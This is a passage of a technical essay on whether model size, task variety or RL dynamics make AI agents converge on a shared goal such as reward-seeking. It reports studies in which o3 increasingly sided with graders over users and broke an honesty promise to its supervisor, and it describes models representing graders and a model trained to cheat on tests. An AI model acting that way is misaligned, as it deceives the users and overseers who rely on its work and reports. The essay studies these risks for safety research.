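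That experiment used small networks and questions with two possible answers. It also compared only the networks' behavior, so it could not detect whether two networks reached the same answers through different internal processes. It would count two designs for the agent with 1,000 tasks as one function if they behaved identically on every test image or task.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the prior more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings, recorded which function each setting produced, and measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers compresses. With an ordinary spread of random weights, a function's probability roughly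 halved with each added bit of complexity.

When the initial weights were spread eight times as widely, the preference for simple functions was much weaker. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average one, but complex functions are so numerous that the networks mostly produced those. After training, these networks usually learned functions more complex than the correct one, and they made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple. The halving rule therefore holds for some network designs and starting conditions, but is not guaranteed to hold for a large language model.

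Complex goals can also be common as a group even if each one is very unlikely. In the networks with ordinary weights, the probability of each function halved with every added bit of complexity while the number of functions doubled, so simple and complex functions were about equally likely overall. Similarly, any given 50-bit goal might be 10^15 times less likely than the simplest goal, but there are about 10^15 such goals.

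For the agent with 1,000 tasks, the argument depends on how many different tables of aims would get a perfect score. If each entry could take any of 1,000 forms without affecting the score, there would be 1,000^1,000 equally good tables, which would offset about 10,000 of the 79,800 bits. Offsetting all of them would take about 80 bits of freedom per entry, which is most of the 100 bits needed to write an entry down.

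### The Levin bound

Carlsmith also mentions a theoretical reason to expect simple functions to be common, the Levin bound. It comes from a theorem Leonid Levin proved in 1974 about running random bits as a program on a universal computer, which can run any program. If the shortest program that produces some output is K bits long, the random bits start with that program with probability 2^−K, so the output is at least that likely. Levin proved that the output's probability is also at most a constant times 2^−K.

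A neural network turns parameter settings into functions, but it isn't a universal computer, and only half of the theorem carries over. For such systems, researchers use the bound

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

where P(x) is the probability of output x, K(x) is now an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. Complex outputs have to be rare. Simple outputs may be common, but the bound allows them to be rare too, since the system may have no efficient way to run the short program that would produce them.

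Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found that many simple outputs are rare in four systems: a very basic model of a computer, economic time series, folded RNA molecules and random polynomial curves. They picked pairs of outputs from the full set and guessed that the simpler one was more likely. They were right between 63% and 80% of the time, where chance would give 50% and the full theorem would give nearly 100%. When they weighted the choice of pairs toward common outputs, accuracy rose to between 78% and 82%.

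*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) helps to explain the exceptions by showing that outputs far below the bound came from inputs that were themselves unusually simple. Such inputs are scarce because most random strings have no pattern. By analogy, a function with a short description could still be improbable if it requires a very orderly arrangement of weights. A shared goal might require such an arrangement, since the network would have to infer the target of each task. So although the bound implies that a long table of separate goals is improbable, a shared goal isn't necessarily likely.

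Carlsmith suspects that the bound may be almost uninformative. For any probability distribution, one can design a code that assigns short strings to likely outcomes and long strings to unlikely ones, which makes likely solutions simple by definition. Belrose and Pope raise the same objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), an essay against the case for expecting schemers. If "simple" just means "likely", an intuition that one goal is simpler is not evidence that it is more likely. The experiments with random weights avoid this objection because they measured complexity independently, with a standard compression method. However, the complexity of 128 yes-or-no answers may have little to do with the number of bits needed to describe a goal.

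### Trading simplicity against accuracy

If the shared aim sometimes misreads a task, enough data can cancel its advantage in simplicity, as in the earlier example. Singular learning theory describes how much accuracy a given amount of simplicity is worth. This branch of statistics, which Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models such as neural networks in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. For each region of parameter space around a solution, it defines a free energy, which is approximately

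F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the average loss (error) per data point, log is the natural logarithm, and the learning coefficient λ measures complexity. A region's probability is proportional to e^−F, so a solution with lower free energy F is more likely. Free energy is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

The second term comes from the volume of parameter settings around a solution. The volume with loss within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n data points, a setting becomes improbable once its loss is worse by much more than 1/n per point, because the total difference is then much more than one nat. The volume of settings that remain probable is therefore about (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

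If the data determine d parameters and the remaining parameters make no difference, λ is d/2. The formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models. Adding parameters that a solution doesn't use leaves λ unchanged, so the complexity penalty depends on an absolute quantity, not on the fraction of the network the solution uses. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to description length by proving that there is a two-part code whose excess length depends on λ when the dataset is large.

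For a model trained on a trillion data points, n = 10^12 and log n is about 27.6. If a more complicated goal needs 50 more parameters and the data determine all of them, λ rises by 25 and the free energy by about 690 nats, which makes that goal 10^300 times less likely than the simpler one. This factor is much larger than the earlier 10^15 because the data fix each parameter to about one part in a million, which takes roughly 20 bits, while Carlsmith allowed one bit per parameter.

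A tiny gain in accuracy is enough to overcome these enormous odds. Dividing 690 nats by a trillion data points gives about 7 × 10^−10 nats per data point. If the more complicated goal lowers the average loss by that much, the two goals are equally likely. A language model's loss is usually more than one nat per token, so this is less than a billionth of the total. For the agent with 1,000 tasks, the 79,800 bits are about 55,300 nats, so the table of aims would have to lower the average loss by 5.5 × 10^−8 nats per data point to be equally likely.

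The compression argument applies to solutions that score equally well. With a trillion data points, their scores would have to match to about seven decimal places. Designs as different as a shared aim and a table would rarely match that closely, so the choice between them would usually depend on accuracy. The table might be more accurate because it never misreads a task, or the shared aim might be more accurate because it handles unusual cases better.

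Simplicity matters more when there is less data, which may be important if goals form mainly during RL. With a million attempts instead of a trillion data points, a difference of 25 in λ amounts to about 345 nats, which an advantage of about 3.5 × 10^−4 nats per attempt would cancel. Two designs that both get full marks on every RL task would score the same, so simplicity could decide between them.

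### A test in a small world

The formula describes an idealised learner that considers every parameter setting at once. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* found that SGD comes close to this in small networks, but there are theoretical reasons to expect differences. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like random sampling from the right distribution if the noise in its steps stayed constant throughout training, was equally strong in every direction and had the right overall strength, but real training doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

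Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to RL and compared it with actual training. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns on average and the best possible reward. Their proof covers tasks in which an optimal policy almost always receives the best possible return. Suppose one policy is simpler by δλ but has a regret higher by δG. The simpler policy is more probable until the number of attempts n reaches the point where

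n / log n = δλ / δG

and the better policy is more probable after that. If δλ were 100 and δG were 0.1, for example, the switch would come after about 9,100 attempts.

For the test, a simulated mouse had to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. Training usually passed through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Each change brought a sharp fall in regret and a rise in estimated complexity. Over 25 runs, the estimates of λ averaged 29.5, 125.5 and 328.3 for the three stages.

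This matches the predicted order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. It also counts against the idea that a preference for simplicity appears only when capacity is limited. The network had enough capacity to represent the final policy from the start, since it eventually learned it, but it still spent long periods on simpler ones. However, the order may instead arise because gradient descent finds the simpler policies more easily.

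Training departed from the idealised picture in other respects. Estimated complexity drifted downward late in the second and third stages, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD gradually finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A network's behaviour may therefore settle long before the network reaches the simplest representation of it, and the network may never reach that representation if training stops early.

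Some runs skipped the second stage. In the formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to the runs, raising the share of episodes with the cheese away from the corner from 40% to 70% delayed the move to the second stage by about 206 gradient steps, even though the mouse had more to gain by giving up its first policy. They leave open how the probabilities in their theory relate to the path that SGD takes, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate when a large model would switch goals.

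The researchers trained networks of a single size, so their experiment can't show whether the preference for simplicity changes as networks grow. They also consider what might happen with many environments. An optimal agent would recognise each environment and tailor its actions to it, but a general habit such as acquiring resources may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. The habit could then be more probable even if it earns somewhat less reward. As with the table of aims, this advantage comes from the number of environments.

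### Networks without a slot for goals

Carlsmith's estimate of 50 parameters assumes that a goal is a pointer in a slot, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope deny that training would produce such a slot. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because a network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one and couldn't use the regularities of a particular task. Developers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts.

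Belrose and Pope expect a network to learn many heuristics, each active in certain contexts. Their view, goal reductionism, holds that a goal is a label people use to summarise a pattern of behaviour. If they are right, whether the agent with 1,000 tasks has one goal or many depends on which summary is most useful, and the network contains no list of goals for training to shorten.

Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit internal objective may be of little use in predicting what a system does. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that estimates the chance of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that with a larger N, the system would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Raising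 N would not make it scheme to prevent lawsuits, for example by blackmailing the hospital's managers, even though one might call avoiding lawsuits its goal.

Their essay also contains evidence against a crude version of the spare-capacity view, in which a larger network fills its extra room with arbitrary material. A network they describe learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost all functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network could add numbers it had not seen. Extra width usually helps networks generalize, as it did in the image experiments by Maddox and colleagues. So a network with room for 1,000 separate aims won't necessarily use that room for them.

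Carlsmith has replied that explicit goals explain a good deal of human behaviour. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they represent both that goal and how the flight serves it. A model that plans in this way would have a goal in more than a loose sense. His argument about scheming assumes that the model is goal-directed and concerns only which goals it would have. He accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models' goals were only convenient summaries of their behaviour.

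The two sides disagree less about the slot itself than they appear to in this exchange. Carlsmith calls the pointer a toy model and expects that goal-directedness in real networks may be "messy".

If Belrose and Pope are right, the estimate of 50 parameters could be far too low. An aim made of many heuristics takes up much more room than a pointer, so replacing 1,000 such aims with one general procedure might save many more parameters. If each task's heuristics took up a million parameters, the 1,000 tasks would need a billion. That is a tenth of a network with 10 billion parameters but only a thousandth of one with a trillion. The pressure from limited room would still fade as networks grow, but it would start out much stronger.

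The free-energy formula gives a different result for the same billion parameters. If the data determine all of them, they add 5 × 10^8 to λ, which raises the free energy by about 0.014 nats per data point over a trillion data points. To survive, the heuristics would have to be more accurate than the general procedure by at least that much, whatever the size of the network. They might well be in a small network that carries out the general procedure badly. In a larger network that makes fewer mistakes with it, they could lose their advantage even though the network has plenty of room for them.

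## The view that task variety and training dynamics matter more than size

The first two views compare finished networks by how much room each arrangement of aims takes up. The third view is about how training updates make one way of thinking more common than another. If it is right, two agents that differ only in parameter count could have much the same aims after training on the same 1,000 tasks, and an agent of fixed size could change its aims considerably as training continued.

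### How a way of thinking spreads

Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that produce a model's better attempts. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models in terms of these computations, which it calls cognitive patterns. A pattern can be as narrow as a robot's habit of grabbing any trash near the centre of its view, or as broad as asking, at the start of every task, what the grader will check. A pattern is influential to the extent that the model would act differently without it.

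*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a pattern's influence after training depends partly on how likely the pattern was beforehand, and partly on how well the behaviour it produces leads to its own reinforcement, usually by earning reward. A simplicity bias could make a compact, general aim more likely from the start, but an aim that earns more reward can still become more influential.

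Suppose the agent with 1,000 tasks sometimes thinks about what the grader will check while it books a trip, and those bookings score well. Training strengthens this habit for travel tasks. The habit can also help with accounting, so if the update carries over, the agent becomes slightly more likely to think about the grader there too. Unlike a rule about matching the traveller's dates, the habit can therefore be reinforced by all 1,000 tasks, even in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

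How far a training update carries over to other tasks depends on how similar they are. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises the idea that a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of competing motivations, and that both effects spread to similar tasks. For example, a habit learned from booking flights should spread to booking hotels sooner than to repairing code.

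The method of grading matters too. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that RL rewards outcomes and so favours reasoning that is good at achieving them. A commenter replies that developers choose this when they design the reward, since a grader could also score the reasoning behind the outcome. If all 1,000 tasks reward only outcomes, the agent, whatever its size, may develop a single outcome-seeking habit because of the grading.

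The state of the model before RL could have a lasting effect. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". If a motivation is already common, the model gets more practice acting on it, which can improve the results and make the motivation more common still.

### Two ways to earn reward

*Physics of RL* turns the selection account into equations. Its toy model divides all attempts at a task into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the agent reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly. In any other attempt it relies on local skill, meaning heuristics that work in one environment and may be little use elsewhere. The expected reward in an environment is

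R = p·g + (1 − p)·h

where p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, g is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts, and h is the average reward of the others. The difference g − h is the skill gap.

All three quantities change during training. Each is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) of an underlying number: z for p, x for g and y for h. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, then in a single environment

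dz/dt = a · p(1 − p) · (g − h)

dx/dt = b · p · g(1 − g)

dy/dt = c · (1 − p) · h(1 − h)

The constants a, b and c are learning rates, which the essay calls learnabilities. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it scores better than local skill. In the other two, each skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage. To take over, it has to become common before local skill catches up.

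In a single environment, this can happen in two ways. Reward-seeking may start with a higher score while local skill improves slowly. Or the two may start with equal scores, and reward-seeking may improve so quickly that it pulls ahead despite getting less practice.

With N identical environments, updates in one also carry over to the others. If a fraction k of each update reaches every other environment, the learning rate is effectively multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)k. The value of k can differ for reward-seeking, skill at reward-seeking, and local skill. If it were the same for all three, adding identical environments would speed them up equally and leave the outcome unchanged. Extra environments favour reward-seeking when it transfers better than local skill. That seems plausible for the agent with 1,000 tasks, because predicting what the grader will check is useful in any of them, whereas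 knowing how to reconcile accounts does not help with booking flights.

### How many environments it takes

The essay defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. Its main result is that this number is higher for models that initially reason about reward less often.

The equations show why. While reward-seeking is rare, 1/p falls at a rate proportional to the skill gap. Let G be the skill gap added up over the time that local skill takes to catch up, and let p₀ be the starting value of p. If reward-seeking carries over fully between environments and neither skill carries over at all, it takes over when roughly

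N > 1 / (a · p₀ · G)

In an invented example, the learning rates are all 1, reward-seeking attempts score 0.8 on average at the start, and other attempts score 0.5. G is then about 0.83. If one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at the start, the threshold is about 1,200 environments. The agent with 1,000 tasks would fall below that threshold, and reward-seeking would reach only about 0.6% of its attempts before local skill caught up. If two attempts in 1,000 were reward-seeking at the start, the threshold would be about 600, and reward-seeking would take over in the same agent.

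Reducing p₀ tenfold raises the threshold tenfold. This simplified rule gives a straight line on a log-log graph, and the boundary in *Physics of RL* is nearly straight too. Researchers have found a comparable threshold for in-context learning, where some small networks switch from relying on memorized tasks to using a general method once training includes enough different tasks.

Environments in the toy model train in parallel, so adding more of them also adds training. To separate the two effects in the invented example, suppose the agent has a total budget of 5,000 units of training and one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at the start. One unit trains one environment for one unit of time. With 100 environments, each gets 50 units. Local skill catches up after about 6.5 units, and reward-seeking stays near one attempt in 1,000. With 5,000 environments, each gets only one unit. Local skill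 barely improves anywhere, so the skill gap stays open and reward-seeking takes over.

In this example, variety matters even when the total amount of training stays the same. But with a training budget below about 3,300 units, no number of environments would be enough, because the skill gap never exceeds 0.3 while reward-seeking is rare, so the advantage of reward-seeking builds up too slowly. A model with varied training but little RL could therefore keep its separate aims.

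The essay then drops the assumption that all environments are the same. In its simulations, environments are points in an abstract space, and updates transfer less between environments that are farther apart. Learning rates, starting skills and starting propensities vary at random. The simulations used up to 10,000 environments, arranged in a cloud in 4 or 100 dimensions or in a 4-dimensional pattern with more outliers. Reward-seeking still grew with the number of environments, as long as it gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred no worse than local skills. The critical diversity depended on the starting propensity in a similar way in all three arrangements.

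These simulations don't give a realistic estimate of the threshold, so they can't show whether an AI company with 1,000 environments is above or below it. The author rescaled the distances in each arrangement so that the critical diversity would match at one chosen starting propensity, which means the slopes of the lines are meaningful but the numbers of environments are not.

### What the toy model leaves out

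The equations don't include parameter count, so the model can't be evidence that size is unimportant. It shows only that a general habit can spread without any pressure to save capacity.

The author acknowledges the essay's other simplifications. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, although a real attempt may mix the two. It adds transfer from different environments linearly. It trains on all environments at once, though the author also tried a curriculum of increasing difficulty and saw much the same pattern.

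The least realistic assumption may be that improving at a task through local skill doesn't help reward-seeking attempts. An agent that has learned to write better code can surely use that skill when trying to please a grader. The essay suggests a variant in which local skill helps reward-seeking but not the reverse, and predicts that reward-seeking would win more easily in that case.

One commenter objects that the model leaves out the resources needed to learn skills. If learning 1,000 local skills takes many resources and reward-seeking performs as well with few, training should end up with reward-seeking, however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill in each environment, learning it as well would be a waste. This objection brings back the compression argument, since parameters may be one of those resources. If the resources needed mattered less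 in larger networks, the outcome would depend on size after all.

The same commenter points out that wide transfer doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other abilities. Arithmetic, for example, is also useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. The equations describe any general pattern that earns reward, so task variety could equally spread careful checking or an aim to do what the user wants. Which pattern becomes dominant depends on how strongly the model tends toward each one at the start, how well each scores and how well each transfers.

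Another commenter doubts that general motives are always easier to learn. Thinking about reward might help an agent explore and apply what it learned elsewhere, but a drive specific to one context might instead direct its attention to the most effective strategies there. For example, an agent that likes tidy accounts may notice a discrepancy sooner than one thinking about how its work will be graded.

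A third objection concerns the definition of reward-seeking. The author explains in the comments that the model covers only whether the agent thinks about the grading process and optimises for it, and that such an agent may behave perfectly well. A shared goal of this kind would therefore not have to be harmful. A commenter responds that this definition combines two distinctions, whether the agent plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as part of the world it can influence. An agent can plan carefully to maximise what a reward function measures without ever considering tampering with the function.

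### Measuring selection

An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, can measure selection in real training runs. Soubki and colleagues show that it applies to RL. Give every possible output a score s for how strongly it shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the output's probability. The change in the average level T of the trait is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

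where E is an average over the model's outputs. The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when outputs with the trait become more likely. The other term, called transmission, covers cases in which the score of a given output changes as the network changes. This can happen when s measures something inside the network. It can't happen when s depends only on the text, because a flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

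If an agent considers the grader in 10% of its outputs and a training step makes each of those outputs 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 15%, and the covariance is 0.05. If the agent never considers the grader, selection cannot make that behavior more common. Soubki and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to occur in good responses and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones, but a trait absent from every response could not spread.

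They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a user's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right in at least 50% of training questions, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, but when they were right in 25% or less, it ignored them. The example question has four options, so suggestions that are right 25% of the time are no better than guessing. The same network learned different habits depending on how useful a shortcut was in training.

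The equation's estimate of the total change was close to direct measurement, differing by less than 0.033 on average at the end of training. In another test, on internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Both tests check how well the equation accounts for changes that have already happened, since computing ω requires the model from both before and after the training step. Soubki and colleagues explain that the equation can't forecast a training run by itself.

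*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a similar purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it across different RL pipelines and models.

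So in this example, variety has an effect even when the total amount of training stays the same. But with a training budget below about 3,300 units, no number of environments would be enough, because while reward-seeking is rare, the skill gap never exceeds 0.3 and its advantage can't accumulate fast enough. A model with varied training but little RL could therefore keep its separate aims.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

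Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model's aims can change while its size stays fixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run, which was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader,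 the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

The researchers set two authorities against each other because models tend to treat different authorities as agreeing, which makes it unclear which one a model is trying to please. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. To check the method, the researchers applied it to versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks.

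The o3 experiment used three choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as RL went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users, the leadership and EU law against one another. That counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at acting on the documents' contents, since this should have affected every pair of authorities.

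The result was more striking in a test of honesty, where the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, which the researchers use because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

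Parameter count can't explain this difference, because both versions come from the same run. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of task variety, because later versions had more RL and the researchers didn't compare runs with few and many environments. The result supports the third view's claim about training dynamics, but the claim about variety still rests on the toy model.

It is also unclear how widely the aim applies. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and limit their claims to the coding settings they tested. A model might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on other habits in ordinary conversation. For the agent with 1,000 tasks, reward-seeking limited to code would be one broad entry in design A's table, covering a large family of coding tasks, rather than the single aim of design B.

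The same method showed a large effect from what a model learns in training. An ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests. Training on one kind of misbehaviour apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general, again without a larger network.

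Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same tendency in other companies' models. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in. This difference grew during training, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader lowered its reward. The lower reward suggests that this representation helped the model score well, which a pattern must do for RL to select it.

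Adding more varied tasks can remove narrow shortcuts but may not remove a general tendency to seek reward. When a model learns an unintended cue, developers can usually add tasks in which the cue and the intended aim conflict, so that following the cue loses reward. But a model that seeks reward and correctly predicts what the grader will reward also scores well on the new tasks.

### No effect in Olmo 3

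*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a December replication attempt, did not find the effect reported for o3 in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, which scores a model on answers that can be checked automatically. So this kind of RL doesn't always make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards.

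The selection account allows for both results. Olmo 3 may have started with too little reasoning about graders, trained on too few environments, or stopped training before reward-seeking could spread. Its size could also have played a part. But because the account can explain an effect and its absence equally well, neither result supports it much unless researchers measure starting propensity, skill gap and transfer in advance and use them to predict which models will change. The two models also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause.

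### Where parameter count could enter

The toy model's equations suggest three places where size could matter. These are inferences, since the o3 and Olmo 3 studies did not compare models that differ only in parameter count.

Size could matter most directly through starting propensity. A model has to represent the idea of a grader before it can reason about one, and a very small network may not represent it at all. RL would then have no reasoning about graders to select, however varied the tasks. A larger network that has learned more about how developers train AI systems might think about graders occasionally from the start. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect more situationally aware models to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with the same amount of RL. In the invented example, raising the starting propensity from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would lower the threshold from about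 1,200 environments to about 120.

Making a model larger could widen or narrow the skill gap. A larger model may be better at working out what a grader will check, which would raise its score from reward-seeking, but it may also be better at the tasks themselves. If the score of reward-seeking attempts starts at 0.9 instead of 0.8 and local skill stays at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 570 environments. If local skill also rises to 0.7, the threshold is about 1,430, which is higher than for the smaller model. General improvement in capability therefore needn't bring a shared goal closer. The effect depends on which of the two skills improves more and how fast local skill then catches up.

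Transfer is the hardest to predict. A larger network might represent "what the grader wants" in the same way across coding, travel and accounting, so that an update in one task affects the others. Or it might use its spare capacity to keep a separate version of the idea for each kind of task, so that updates carry over less. In the example, if only half of each update carried over, the threshold would double to about 2,400 environments.

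*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could measure these quantities in small language models. Researchers would choose or construct environments where reasoning about reward helps, and initially train the model to do some of this reasoning. They would then run RL on each environment separately and measure how far the habit of reasoning about reward and the skills learned spread to the others. Next, they would train on increasingly large sets of environments to see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting propensity. Repeating this with two models of different sizes, using the same environments and amount of RL, would show how much, if at all, size changes each of the three quantities.

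## Do networks with spare capacity still reuse features across tasks?

How far a training update carries over from one task to another depends partly on whether the network uses the same internal parts for both. A network with spare capacity could build separate parts for each task. Theorists have studied this in a simple network with one output per task and many more hidden units than the tasks need. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive. The unit's output is called a feature, and each task has its own weight on each feature.

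In these networks, tasks can keep sharing features no matter how much spare capacity there is, as long as training keeps the weights small and can change the features. Sharing helps because it reduces the total size of the weights, even when the network isn't short of capacity.

### Why small weights favour shared features

Developers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) derive what this penalty is equivalent to when a network is trained on several tasks.

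For one hidden unit, let w be the list of weights coming in and v the list of weights going out, one for each task. Multiplying every weight in w by 10 and dividing every weight in v by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. What matters is the direction of w and the effective weights m = v‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squares). If z stands for that length, the unit adds

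z² + ‖m‖² / z²

to the penalty. Training is free to choose z, and the total is smallest when z² = ‖m‖, where it equals 2‖m‖. For T tasks, the penalty over all hidden units h is therefore

2 Σ_h √(m_h1² + m_h2² + … + m_hT²)

Statisticians call this penalty a group lasso. Because the square root covers all the tasks that use a feature, each extra task adds less to the penalty than the one before.

Suppose two tasks each need one feature with an effective weight of 1. Leaving out the constant factor of 2, the weight penalty is √2, or about 1.41, if the tasks share a feature and 2 if they don't. For 100 such tasks, the penalty is 10 with a shared feature and 100 with separate ones. For the agent with 1,000 tasks, the penalties are about 32 and 1,000.

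A task adds very little to the penalty on weights when it uses a feature that other tasks already use heavily. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2021) gives an example. If two tasks each have a weight of 100 on a feature, a third task can add a weight of 1 and raise the penalty by only about 0.0035. If no task uses the feature yet, adding the same weight raises the penalty by 1.

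The penalty doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. Unused units have weights of zero and add nothing to it, so the same solution has the same penalty in a network ten times as wide. Extra units can still make a solution with a lower penalty possible, but Heiss and colleagues prove that a hidden layer needs at most one unit more than the product of the number of training examples and the number of outputs. Beyond that width, adding units doesn't change the pressure to share features. By contrast, the benefit of freeing parameters for other uses keeps shrinking as a network gets larger.

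With 1,000 outputs and a million training examples, that guarantee applies only to networks with more than a billion hidden units, far more than any real layer has. The result may also hold for much narrower networks, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### Rich and lazy training

The derivation assumes that training changes the weights on both sides of a hidden unit, as it does in the rich regime. In the lazy regime, the incoming weights stay where they started, and weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The penalty for two tasks with unit weights is then 2 whether or not they share a feature, and for 100 tasks it is 100, so sharing doesn't reduce the penalty. Heiss and colleagues prove that with a penalty of this kind, training the tasks together gives exactly the same functions as training them separately, because the sum splits into a separate piece for each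 task.

The size of the starting weights helps determine which regime applies. Lippl and Lindsey draw on work by Woodworth and colleagues on simplified linear networks trained without weight decay. Training ended at the solution with the smallest sum of squares when the starting weights were large, and at the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few features, when they were small. The group lasso reduces to the absolute-value penalty when there is only one task. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already derived this penalty from weight decay in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer.

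Width also matters because of how developers scale the weights. With the standard scaling, a wider network can change its output by the same amount while each hidden unit changes less. The online essay *generalization and infinite width* explains that, in the limit of infinite width, the hidden layers stay in their starting state. A different scaling avoids this. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) describes the Maximal Update Parametrization, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the width so that every layer keeps learning. Two very wide networks of the same width can therefore differ in how much their hidden layers learn.

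In the lazy regime, extra width can even dilute a good feature. *infinite width mlps as an ensemble prior*, another online essay, is about whether a network would rely on features that perfectly match the training labels or on a large mixture of random ones. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each labelled 1 or −1, and one perfect feature. If training minimises the sum of squared weights, the perfect feature supplies about a tenth of the output when there are 10,000 random features, and about a thousandth when there are a million. If training instead penalises the weights' absolute values, using the perfect feature alone always gives the smallest penalty, because each random feature is wrong on some examples and any mixture that includes them needs a larger total weight. Widening a network could therefore shrink a useful general feature's contribution in the lazy regime but not in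 the rich one.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves a related result for networks trained from very small initial weights. Early in training, the hidden units hardly affect one another, and those pointing in the directions that best match the labels grow much faster than the rest. The influential units then cluster around a few directions, so the network behaves like a much smaller one. The data determine these directions, and adding hidden units doesn't change them. The proof covers only a single classification task, but it counts against the idea that a network with many spare units will use them to learn different features.

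### Infinitely wide networks

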